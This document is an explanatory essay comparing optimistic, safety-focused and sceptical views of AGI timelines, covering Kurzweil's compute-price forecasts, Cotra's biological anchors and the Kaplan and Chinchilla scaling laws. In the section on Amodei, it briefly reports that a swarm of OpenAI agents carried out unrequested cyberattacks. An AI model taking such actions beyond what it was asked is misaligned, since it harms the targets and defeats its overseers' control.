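# Optimistic views on when AGI arrives, whether scaling suffices and what abundance follows, and how they differ from safety-focused views

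## Who the optimists are and where they stand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Optimists believe, in varying combinations, that AGI is near, that more computing power and data will provide most of what is still needed to reach it, and that it will make the world far richer and healthier. They include futurists, the heads of the largest AI companies, venture capitalists and a few economists. Their best-known opponents, who are safety-focused, give priority to preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI, and many of them expect AGI just as soon. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will be able to control such systems, how much harm delay would do and who should decide how fast development goes. A third group doubts that AI will transform society quickly and thinks the urgency on both sides is misplaced.

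### The terms

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It would outdo every accountant and chemist alive, whereas an AGI might do the work of a good one.

The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a history of such predictions, trace the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The word's meaning has varied since then. By 2013 the researcher Anders Sandberg had listed nine overlapping theories of the singularity, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also uses the word for the merging of humans with machines.

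Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes social media feeds as misaligned AI because their algorithms exploit what keeps people scrolling, against what those people want in the long run. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could include people surviving under a regime, run by humans or machines, that they can never undo.

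### How the definition moves the date

AGI is the hardest of these terms to define, and a forecast of its arrival depends heavily on the definition used. Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it can work largely on its own and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". The charter dates from April 2018, when The Next Web reported on it in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The definition doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, by how much or at what cost.

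The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters, uses a much more demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. Leaving physical work aside, a system that mastered every office profession except trial law would comfortably pass OpenAI's test but fail LEAP's. So would a system that mastered every office profession but cost six times as much as human labour.

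Estimates of when AGI arrives differ by more than two decades. On 3 September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that the term had become marketing. In the LEAP panel's survey, conducted in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of its happening by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047.

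The definition cannot explain all of that gap. Brockman had a product to launch, and the panellists answered before they could have seen it. Their forecasts may also have lagged slightly behind progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on the same measure.

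Money also once depended on how AGI was defined. Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold at a system that could generate $100 billion in profit, according to a leaked agreement cited in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025). Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### From Vinge to the AI companies

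The modern argument begins with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in the paper. The first is that technology keeps accelerating. The second is an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI improves AI. The third is rivalry, since people have so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they will do whatever it takes to build them first.

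Vinge thought these forces made the outcome inevitable, and Kurzweil later thought the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more cautiously that such a transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. The difference matters in practice because someone who believes that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does has little reason to ask whether to build it and a strong incentive to build it first. Fisher and Severini point out that this belief therefore fuels the race its holders expect. Vinge also counted human extinction among the possible results, which makes his paper an early source for both the optimistic and the safety-focused views.

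The extropians were the first to turn this hope into a movement. The philosopher Max More co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, using the name to mean the opposite of entropy. Technologists and libertarians who wanted longer lives, greater intelligence and the settlement of space gathered around it. In the 1990s, a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their mailing list for reaching the singularity as soon as possible. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help bring it about.

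Yudkowsky had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it, but he abandoned that assumption over the next few years. He came to think that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and that it can serve almost any goal, including ones that leave no room for people. His institute turned to the problem of making AI safe, and in 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the largest models. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares decline to name a year when superintelligence will arrive. They also don't insist that today's methods will reach it, since they expect developers to look for other methods if progress stalls.

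Several founders of the leading AI companies shared the safety camp's concerns. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and a year later Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and by December he had co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others. In its charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI also argued that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough, so it had to be at the cutting edge itself.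 Dario Amodei, who had worked on AI safety since 2016, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 for much the same reasons.

### Four kinds of optimist

Singularitarians expect the singularity and think it desirable. Kurzweil, who infers its date from the falling price of computing, predicts it will happen in the mid-2040s and calls it humanity's "destiny". According to Fisher and Severini, he also expects intelligence to eventually spread from Earth and reorganise the matter of the universe to compute. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, started Singularity University with Kurzweil in 2008. He focuses on more practical benefits, arguing that technology makes scarce goods cheap and will do the same for food, energy, schooling and medicine.

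The company leaders promise something similar, but sooner. Altman wrote in 2025 that "the takeoff has started" and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. In early December 2026 he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). In an interview for Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the debate over how far text models can go is settled: "it is going to go to AGI". Hassabis has suggested that AI could end disease within about a decade.

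But these men attach a condition to the promise. Altman plans to solve the alignment problem first, and only then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *Our principles*, a statement of company policy, Altman (2026) foresaw periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and rival developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause on the largest models, yet founded an AI company the same year. He is building AI even though his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe has hovered between 10% and 20%, as Shontell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*.

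Accelerationists drop the condition and say AI development should go as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, at first under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, helped found their movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, in 2022. Its most powerful ally is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argues that AI is code that people build, own and control, so people who fear it will turn on them are confused. He says those who spread this fear are either "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", company heads who would profit from rules that keep newcomers out. Hanna and Bender quote his forecast, which he means as good news, that AI will "crash wages" and bring a "consumer cornucopia" in which goods cost next to nothing to produce.

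The founders of Mechanize reach a similar view through economics. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had worked together at the forecasting group Epoch AI, started the company in 2025 with the stated aim of automating all work in the economy. They want this to happen soon because they think the gains in output would be enormous. But in an interview that spring, Erdil and Besiroglu described AGI as still decades away, a long timeline by San Francisco standards. Mechanize is the clearest case of wanting to hurry AGI without expecting it to arrive early.

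### The split among the safety-focused

Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unsafe AI, thinks "AI safety" now refers to two incompatible projects. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) calls them Camp A and Camp B. People in Camp A say superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, so their own company or country should build it first, and carefully. People in Camp B say nobody should race to build it, because it would be uncontrollable or would leave humanity disempowered or dead.

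Tegmark tells the camps apart by which statements they signed. In 2023 members of both camps, including Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 a second statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and with strong public support. Tegmark offered it to the head of every leading American AI company, and none signed. He also finds that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which a company may not sell until independent experts have approved them.

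Camp A has a better argument than inevitability, though Tegmark does not give it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that the choice between safety and capability is a false one, because the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that is right, someone who does not work with the most capable models cannot learn how to make them safe.

The replies to Tegmark on the forum LessWrong raised other problems. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, would not sign because superintelligence has no agreed definition and because he thought a ban would drive the work into secrecy. Another reader, who had signed in 2023, objected to the demand for public support, noting that the public had once opposed good things such as seatbelts and the smallpox vaccine. Others fitted neither camp. One wanted governments to try hard for a global agreement but did not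 want a relatively responsible developer to stop alone in the meantime. Camp B includes both people who would never build superintelligence and people who would build it once it was safe, though several commenters thought the two groups should do the same things now.

A signature is also an imperfect measure of belief. An employee of one top company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he weren't worried that it might hurt his career. Still, the 2025 statement separates the people who would forbid the race from those who are running it, which the word "safety" alone no longer does.

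### Those who doubt the transformation

Fisher and Severini group Kurzweil and Yudkowsky together as "transformationalists", who believe that AGI is on the horizon and will remake society. They argue that the choice between hope and dread is secondary. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google over his fears about AI. Hinton has attributed the difference between the hopeful and the fearful to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

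Sceptics of various kinds disagree with both groups. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender deny that AGI refers to any imminent technology. They describe a chatbot as a program that does one thing well, predicting words from other words, and regard talk of AGI, hopeful or fearful, as cover for taking public money and neglecting present social needs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are milder sceptics who treat AI as a "normal technology", important in the way electricity was. They expect it to take decades to spread and think people can control it with ordinary safeguards.

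The description of chatbots is out of date, since models now run long software tasks on their own. The doubt about speed has held up better. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how important AI will be by 2040, they put the most weight, 35%, on a technology of the century, comparable to electricity. They gave 24% to something on the scale of agriculture, 11% to something on the scale of the rise of humans, and 30% to lesser outcomes. The optimists and the safety-focused both put most of their probability on the agriculture and rise-of-humans outcomes, to which the experts gave a combined 35%, up from the previous summer.

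### Four questions, and the people who fit two columns

| Question | Optimists | Safety-focused | Doubters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AGI near? | Brockman: the "AGI era" has arguably begun | Yudkowsky: it may be, but nobody can name the year | Hanna and Bender: the term refers to nothing imminent |
| Does scaling (more compute, more data, larger models) suffice? | Brockman: text models will get there | Yudkowsky: unknown, and developers would find another way | Hanna and Bender: no, word prediction is one narrow skill |
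| Will it be controllable? | Andreessen: yes, people build it and own it | Tegmark: whether that is even possible is in dispute | Narayanan and Kapoor: yes, with ordinary safeguards |
| Should we hurry? | Verdon: yes, as fast as possible | Tegmark: no, prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Hanna and Bender: attend to present problems instead |

Amodei holds both optimistic and safety-focused views. He has written at length about AI's benefits, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create "a world of abundance". He mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Kurzweil would not dispute any of that passage. Yet the essay calls for a slowdown. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported his warning that humanity was entering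 a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", and by September he wanted developers to pace the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

He gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because people could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He doesn't want a halt now either, but he thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. He would want any slowdown to last no longer than the lead American companies hold over China.

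Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all publicly endorsed the essay within nine hours of its appearance. So the company leaders now give something close to the safety-focused answer to the last question in the table, at least in words. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the episode was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

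Safety-focused writers also criticize Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build it. Mowshowitz, who has long warned of the dangers, complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei keeps opening with AI's great potential and the assurance that all will be well if everyone does their job, and that he asserts this more than he argues for it.

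## Kurzweil's forecast from the price of computing

Ray Kurzweil bases his AI forecasts on the price of computing. He tracks how much calculation a dollar buys, estimates how much a human brain performs, and works out when that amount will be cheap. He then adds some years for developing the software. Using this method, he forecasts human-level AI in 2029, a date he first published in 1999, and the singularity in 2045.

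### The calculation

Kurzweil measures computing by calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) preferred this to counting the transistors on a chip because it also reflects improvements in circuit design. According to Kurzweil's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and about half a trillion by 2023. That is roughly 56 doublings in 84 years, or one every eighteen months.

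He estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he was using 10¹⁶, which he thought would be enough to reproduce what every region of the brain does. Copying the behaviour of each neuron would take about 10¹⁹.

To find when that would become cheap, he fitted a curve to the computers of the twentieth century. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his best-known book, gives it as

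log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 2023 the formula gives 10¹⁶, one human brain. But half a trillion calculations per dollar comes to only 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about a twentieth of what he had forecast. Inflation between the two sets of figures explains only a small part of the gap.

Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, puts the doubling time for the computing power that $1,000 buys at about sixteen months. At that rate, a twentyfold improvement from the 2023 level of 5 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ takes 4.3 doublings, or just under six years. If the brain needs only 10¹⁴, then $1,000 already bought enough computing power about three years before 2023.

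| Calculations per second in one brain | Year $1,000 buys it, by the 2005 formula | Year $1,000 buys it, from the 2023 price, doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | about 2017 | about 2020 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | about 2029 |
| 10¹⁹ | about 2031 | about 2042 |

A hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing power therefore moves the date by only six to nine years. This makes the method very attractive, since nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of a hundred. But Kurzweil's own estimates differ by much more than a factor of a hundred. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he had figured on needing about a trillion calculations per second, or 10¹². He may have been speaking loosely, but taken at face value, that figure puts the crossing in about 2011, three decades before the crossing for 10¹⁹.

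### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects the price of computing to keep falling steadily because of what he calls the "law of accelerating returns." He argues that people use each generation of technology to build the next one, so progress speeds up. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the old ones.

His simplest model has two parts. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, W. Knowledge in turn grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

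V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these make W, and so V, grow exponentially. Kurzweil then adds a second loop, in which people spend more on improving computers as they become more useful, so the resources devoted to computing, N, also grow exponentially. Knowledge now grows at the rate c₂NV, which produces a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. He found support for this in the record of 49 machines, which showed computing power per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

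Progress in any one technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the technology nears its physical limits. Kurzweil expects another technology to take over each time, because the demand for cheaper computing remains and the accumulated knowledge carries over. He counts five technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would come next.

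Computing per dollar has kept growing exponentially since then, but the growth has not accelerated as Kurzweil forecast. A dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Yearly doubling would have given about 260,000 times as much, and the formula had the doubling time falling below a year. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his data curved upwards on a logarithmic graph, but in 2024 he told Science Friday that it was "an absolutely straight line". A straight line across 84 years is still remarkable, but it is a weaker claim than his original one. His model has no term for improvements getting harder to find, which may be why it overshot.

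Kurzweil also applies the law far beyond computers. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that he picks examples that fit and leaves out the many technologies that don't. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

His broadest evidence is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) that plots how long ago each major event in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. On logarithmic scales, the points fall near a straight line. But anyone who lists recent history in more detail than ancient history will get much the same line. For example, the chart has separate points for the computer and the personal computer but only one for the whole Cambrian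 explosion, when most animal body plans appeared.

Kurzweil anticipated the objection and combined fifteen lists of events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which show the same acceleration. This rules out the charge that he chose events to fit the pattern, but the compilers all looked back from the same present and would share the same bias.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, contributed two of the lists and reduced the collection to 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil reprinted. In a 2006 review of the book, Modis rejected Kurzweil's interpretation of them, arguing that growth in nature follows S-curves and that the first half of an S-curve is easy to mistake for an exponential. Kurzweil would answer that a new technology starts a new curve whenever the old one flattens. He can point to four such transitions in computing,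 but they cannot show that the series will continue indefinitely, because the whole series might itself be one long S-curve.

### What the two dates mean

Kurzweil's 2029 date combines a hardware forecast with extra time to develop the software. *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked* quotes a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in which Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020, with the software following around 2030. In his 2005 book, he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules they made stricter than usual.

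Kurzweil has lately described the 2029 milestone as AGI. In an October 2024 conversation with Peter Diamandis, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said the AI would match or beat any human at anything a human can do.

The singularity comes sixteen years later because Kurzweil requires much more of it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the original argument:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines therefore add 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as much as all living human brains together.
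2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶. Each year's new machines are then a billion times as powerful as all human brains.
3. Kurzweil judges that the first of these changes is not profound enough to count as a singularity and that the second is.

As AI Impacts points out, he gives no clear reason for setting the threshold at a billion. Doubling humanity's thinking capacity every year would surely be disruptive too. The projected date has also slipped. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months from its 2023 level, $1,000 will not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until about 2073. With higher spending, total computing power would reach his threshold sooner, but a tenfold increase would bring the date forward by only four or five years.

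In Barcelona in March 2025, Kurzweil repeated both forecasts and called 2045 "a conservative estimate". He now describes the singularity as the point when people expand their intelligence a millionfold by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud. He expects tiny robots in the brain to make the connection during the 2030s. The price of computing is little help in predicting when such a connection will work, because that depends on surgery, materials and biology.

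Diamandis asked Kurzweil why the singularity should take until 2045 if machines reach human level in 2029. Kurzweil replied that machines that outdo people in the 2030s would be like having more humans, which is remarkable but short of a singularity. He expects steady exponential progress, without a sudden leap when AI starts to improve itself, though he says it will feel sudden towards the end.

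### How his predictions have turned out

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust the method. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he graded the 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% figure that he and his admirers quote. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that Diamandis is one of those who repeat it.

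The score depends on how one counts the predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports another self-assessment of the same book, in which Kurzweil counted only 108 predictions and rated 102 of them (94%) entirely or essentially correct. Futurists may also be generous judges of their own work. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, written by a futurist who had given a set of his own 1990s forecasts 88% on a similar scale, calls Kurzweil's grades essentially sound.

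Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He was already studying how AI predictions go wrong, and had made Kurzweil's book one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). The volunteers found the predictions about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

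He repeated the exercise for the same book's predictions about 2019. Each volunteer received 105 statements in random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, as *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* explains. Thirty-four people returned more than 3,000 ratings. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports much worse results than those for 2009, with more than half of the predictions strongly wrong.

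A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post about the 2009 results, suggested that outside graders tend not to know about the newest technology, while Kurzweil tends to overestimate how advanced and widespread it is. Graders also differ on how to score compound predictions. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20%, but added that marking each sentence separately would raise it. Even so, no choice of scale could produce a score of 86% from a majority of strongly wrong answers.

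An example in the 2005 book shows how the method can mislead outside computing. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, guessed that within fifty years a drug would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would be available in five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved the effect in mice by blocking a gene. More than twenty years later, effective weight-loss drugs exist, but they work largely by reducing appetite.

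### Whether cheap hardware brings capable machines

Kurzweil has never claimed that hardware alone is enough. He told *Forbes*, in an article excerpted in Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), that "the controversy is focused on the algorithms". His plan for getting them was to reverse-engineer the brain. Scanners were improving exponentially, and he expected working models of all the brain's regions within two decades.

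Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized this plan in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people can get that software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045. They said brain science in particular faces a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more.

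In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read his book and cited only the 2001 essay. His more substantial answer was that the brain's design must be far simpler than its wiring looks, because the genome that specifies it compresses to only about 50 million bytes. The brain must therefore build most of its detail by repeating patterns and by learning.

Allen was right that cheap hardware does not guarantee AGI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a lower estimate of the computing power a brain needs. Grace (2015) calculated from his estimate that in about 2009 the hardware became cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour. She wrote that if hardware had mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have come.

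Yet the complexity brake didn't stop AI, because developers trained large artificial neural networks on data without first working out how the brain works. Kurzweil's 2024 book attributes much of this success to cheaper computing. In 1964 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt told Kurzweil that stacking many layers of artificial neurons would overcome the limits of the single-layer networks of the day. Rosenblatt died before he could test the idea, and for decades hardware was too weak to use it. Between 1969 and 2016 the computing power a dollar buys rose about 2.8 billion times, and networks of a hundred layers became practical.

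Kurzweil was mostly right that cheap computing would make the software possible, but mostly wrong about how people would find it. He could not have predicted from the price curve how long they would take. His timetable also allowed about ten years between brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 and human-level software, and that gap no longer holds, because on present prices the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he equated with the brain will cost $1,000 only in about 2029. If AGI arrives that year, it will be partly because companies were willing to spend billions of dollars on a single system, without waiting for the hardware to reach the price of a home computer.

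### Biological anchors

The most careful version of the method came from the safety-focused side. Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and wanted to know how urgent that risk was. In 2020 she circulated a draft report on when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People usually call the report "biological anchors" because it uses facts about living things to estimate how much computing AI needs.

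Cotra's main improvement on Kurzweil's method was to estimate the cost of training such a system rather than the cost of running it. She assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, close to Kurzweil's figure. A person takes roughly a billion seconds to grow up and learn a profession, so her lowest anchor for training is 10²⁴ calculations. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, assumes that training has to repeat the work of evolution. Four anchors lie in between, three of them based on how much data a neural network of the brain's size would need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then added forecasts of hardware prices, better algorithms and how much developers would be willing to spend.

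The size of that range undermines Kurzweil's claim that errors about the brain hardly matter. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, falling prices alone would take 75 years to close that gap. Cotra therefore spread probabilities over the century, with a median of about 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use calculation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no help in estimating the amount the other needs, and that a single new idea could change the requirement enormously. Cotra did allow for better algorithms in her report, but she modeled them as improving gradually at a steady rate.

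In August 2022 she moved her median estimate for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 35%. One reason was that she now thought a less capable AI might be enough to set off the transformation if it could automate AI research, and that such an AI might need less training than she had assumed.

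## Whether scaling is enough

Scaling means improving AI by using more compute, more data and larger models, without needing new basic ideas. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Kurzweil and Cotra used facts about brains to estimate how much compute AGI needs. Researchers who train neural networks instead made their networks bigger and measured how much they improved. The scaling hypothesis is that continuing to scale will lead to AGI.

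### The hypothesis

The historical argument comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Over seventy years of AI research, he saw researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while and then stopped helping, and eventually simpler methods that used far more computing overtook those programs. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing they get.

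These cases show that general methods tend to beat handcrafted ones once computing is cheap, but not that any particular general method leads to AGI. Sutton never mentions chatbots in his essay, and he calls for agents that make discoveries themselves, as people do. A model that learns from what people have already written doesn't fit that goal well.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern concluded that intelligence may be "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience, at a scale nobody had reached yet. Gwern pointed to GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and had much the same design. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

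He also suggested why prediction might produce general skills. A small network trained on a few sums can memorise them, but storing all the arithmetic on the internet would take far more room than storing the method of addition, so training on all of it favours the method. If the same holds for other subjects, a big enough network learns to reason because reasoning is the most compact way to predict what people write.

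### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how a language model's size affects its performance. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and recorded each model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over a large body of text.

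Loss fell along a regular curve. Ten times the compute multiplied it by about 0.89, whatever the starting point, and doubling the parameters multiplied it by 0.95. For a given number of parameters, the number of layers and their width hardly mattered. The trend held across a range of more than a millionfold, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that it has to flatten before loss reaches zero.

They also gave developers some bad advice, which was to use ten times the compute on a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed it and built huge models, most of them trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that model and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute should make each about 3.2 times larger. The earlier experiments had used the same learning-rate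 schedule for every model, however long it trained, which made short training runs look worse than necessary. To test their result, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the company's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, learned from more than four times as much text, and beat it on most tests.

Their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

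Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

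Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens:

- penalty for size: 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.084
- penalty for data: 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so ten times the compute is enough to train a model with 221 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to about 1.86. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. With unlimited compute and text, it would reach 18.5%.

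The constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 of the models from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, then refitted the formula. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the errors worse.

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
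| Loss of a perfect predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |

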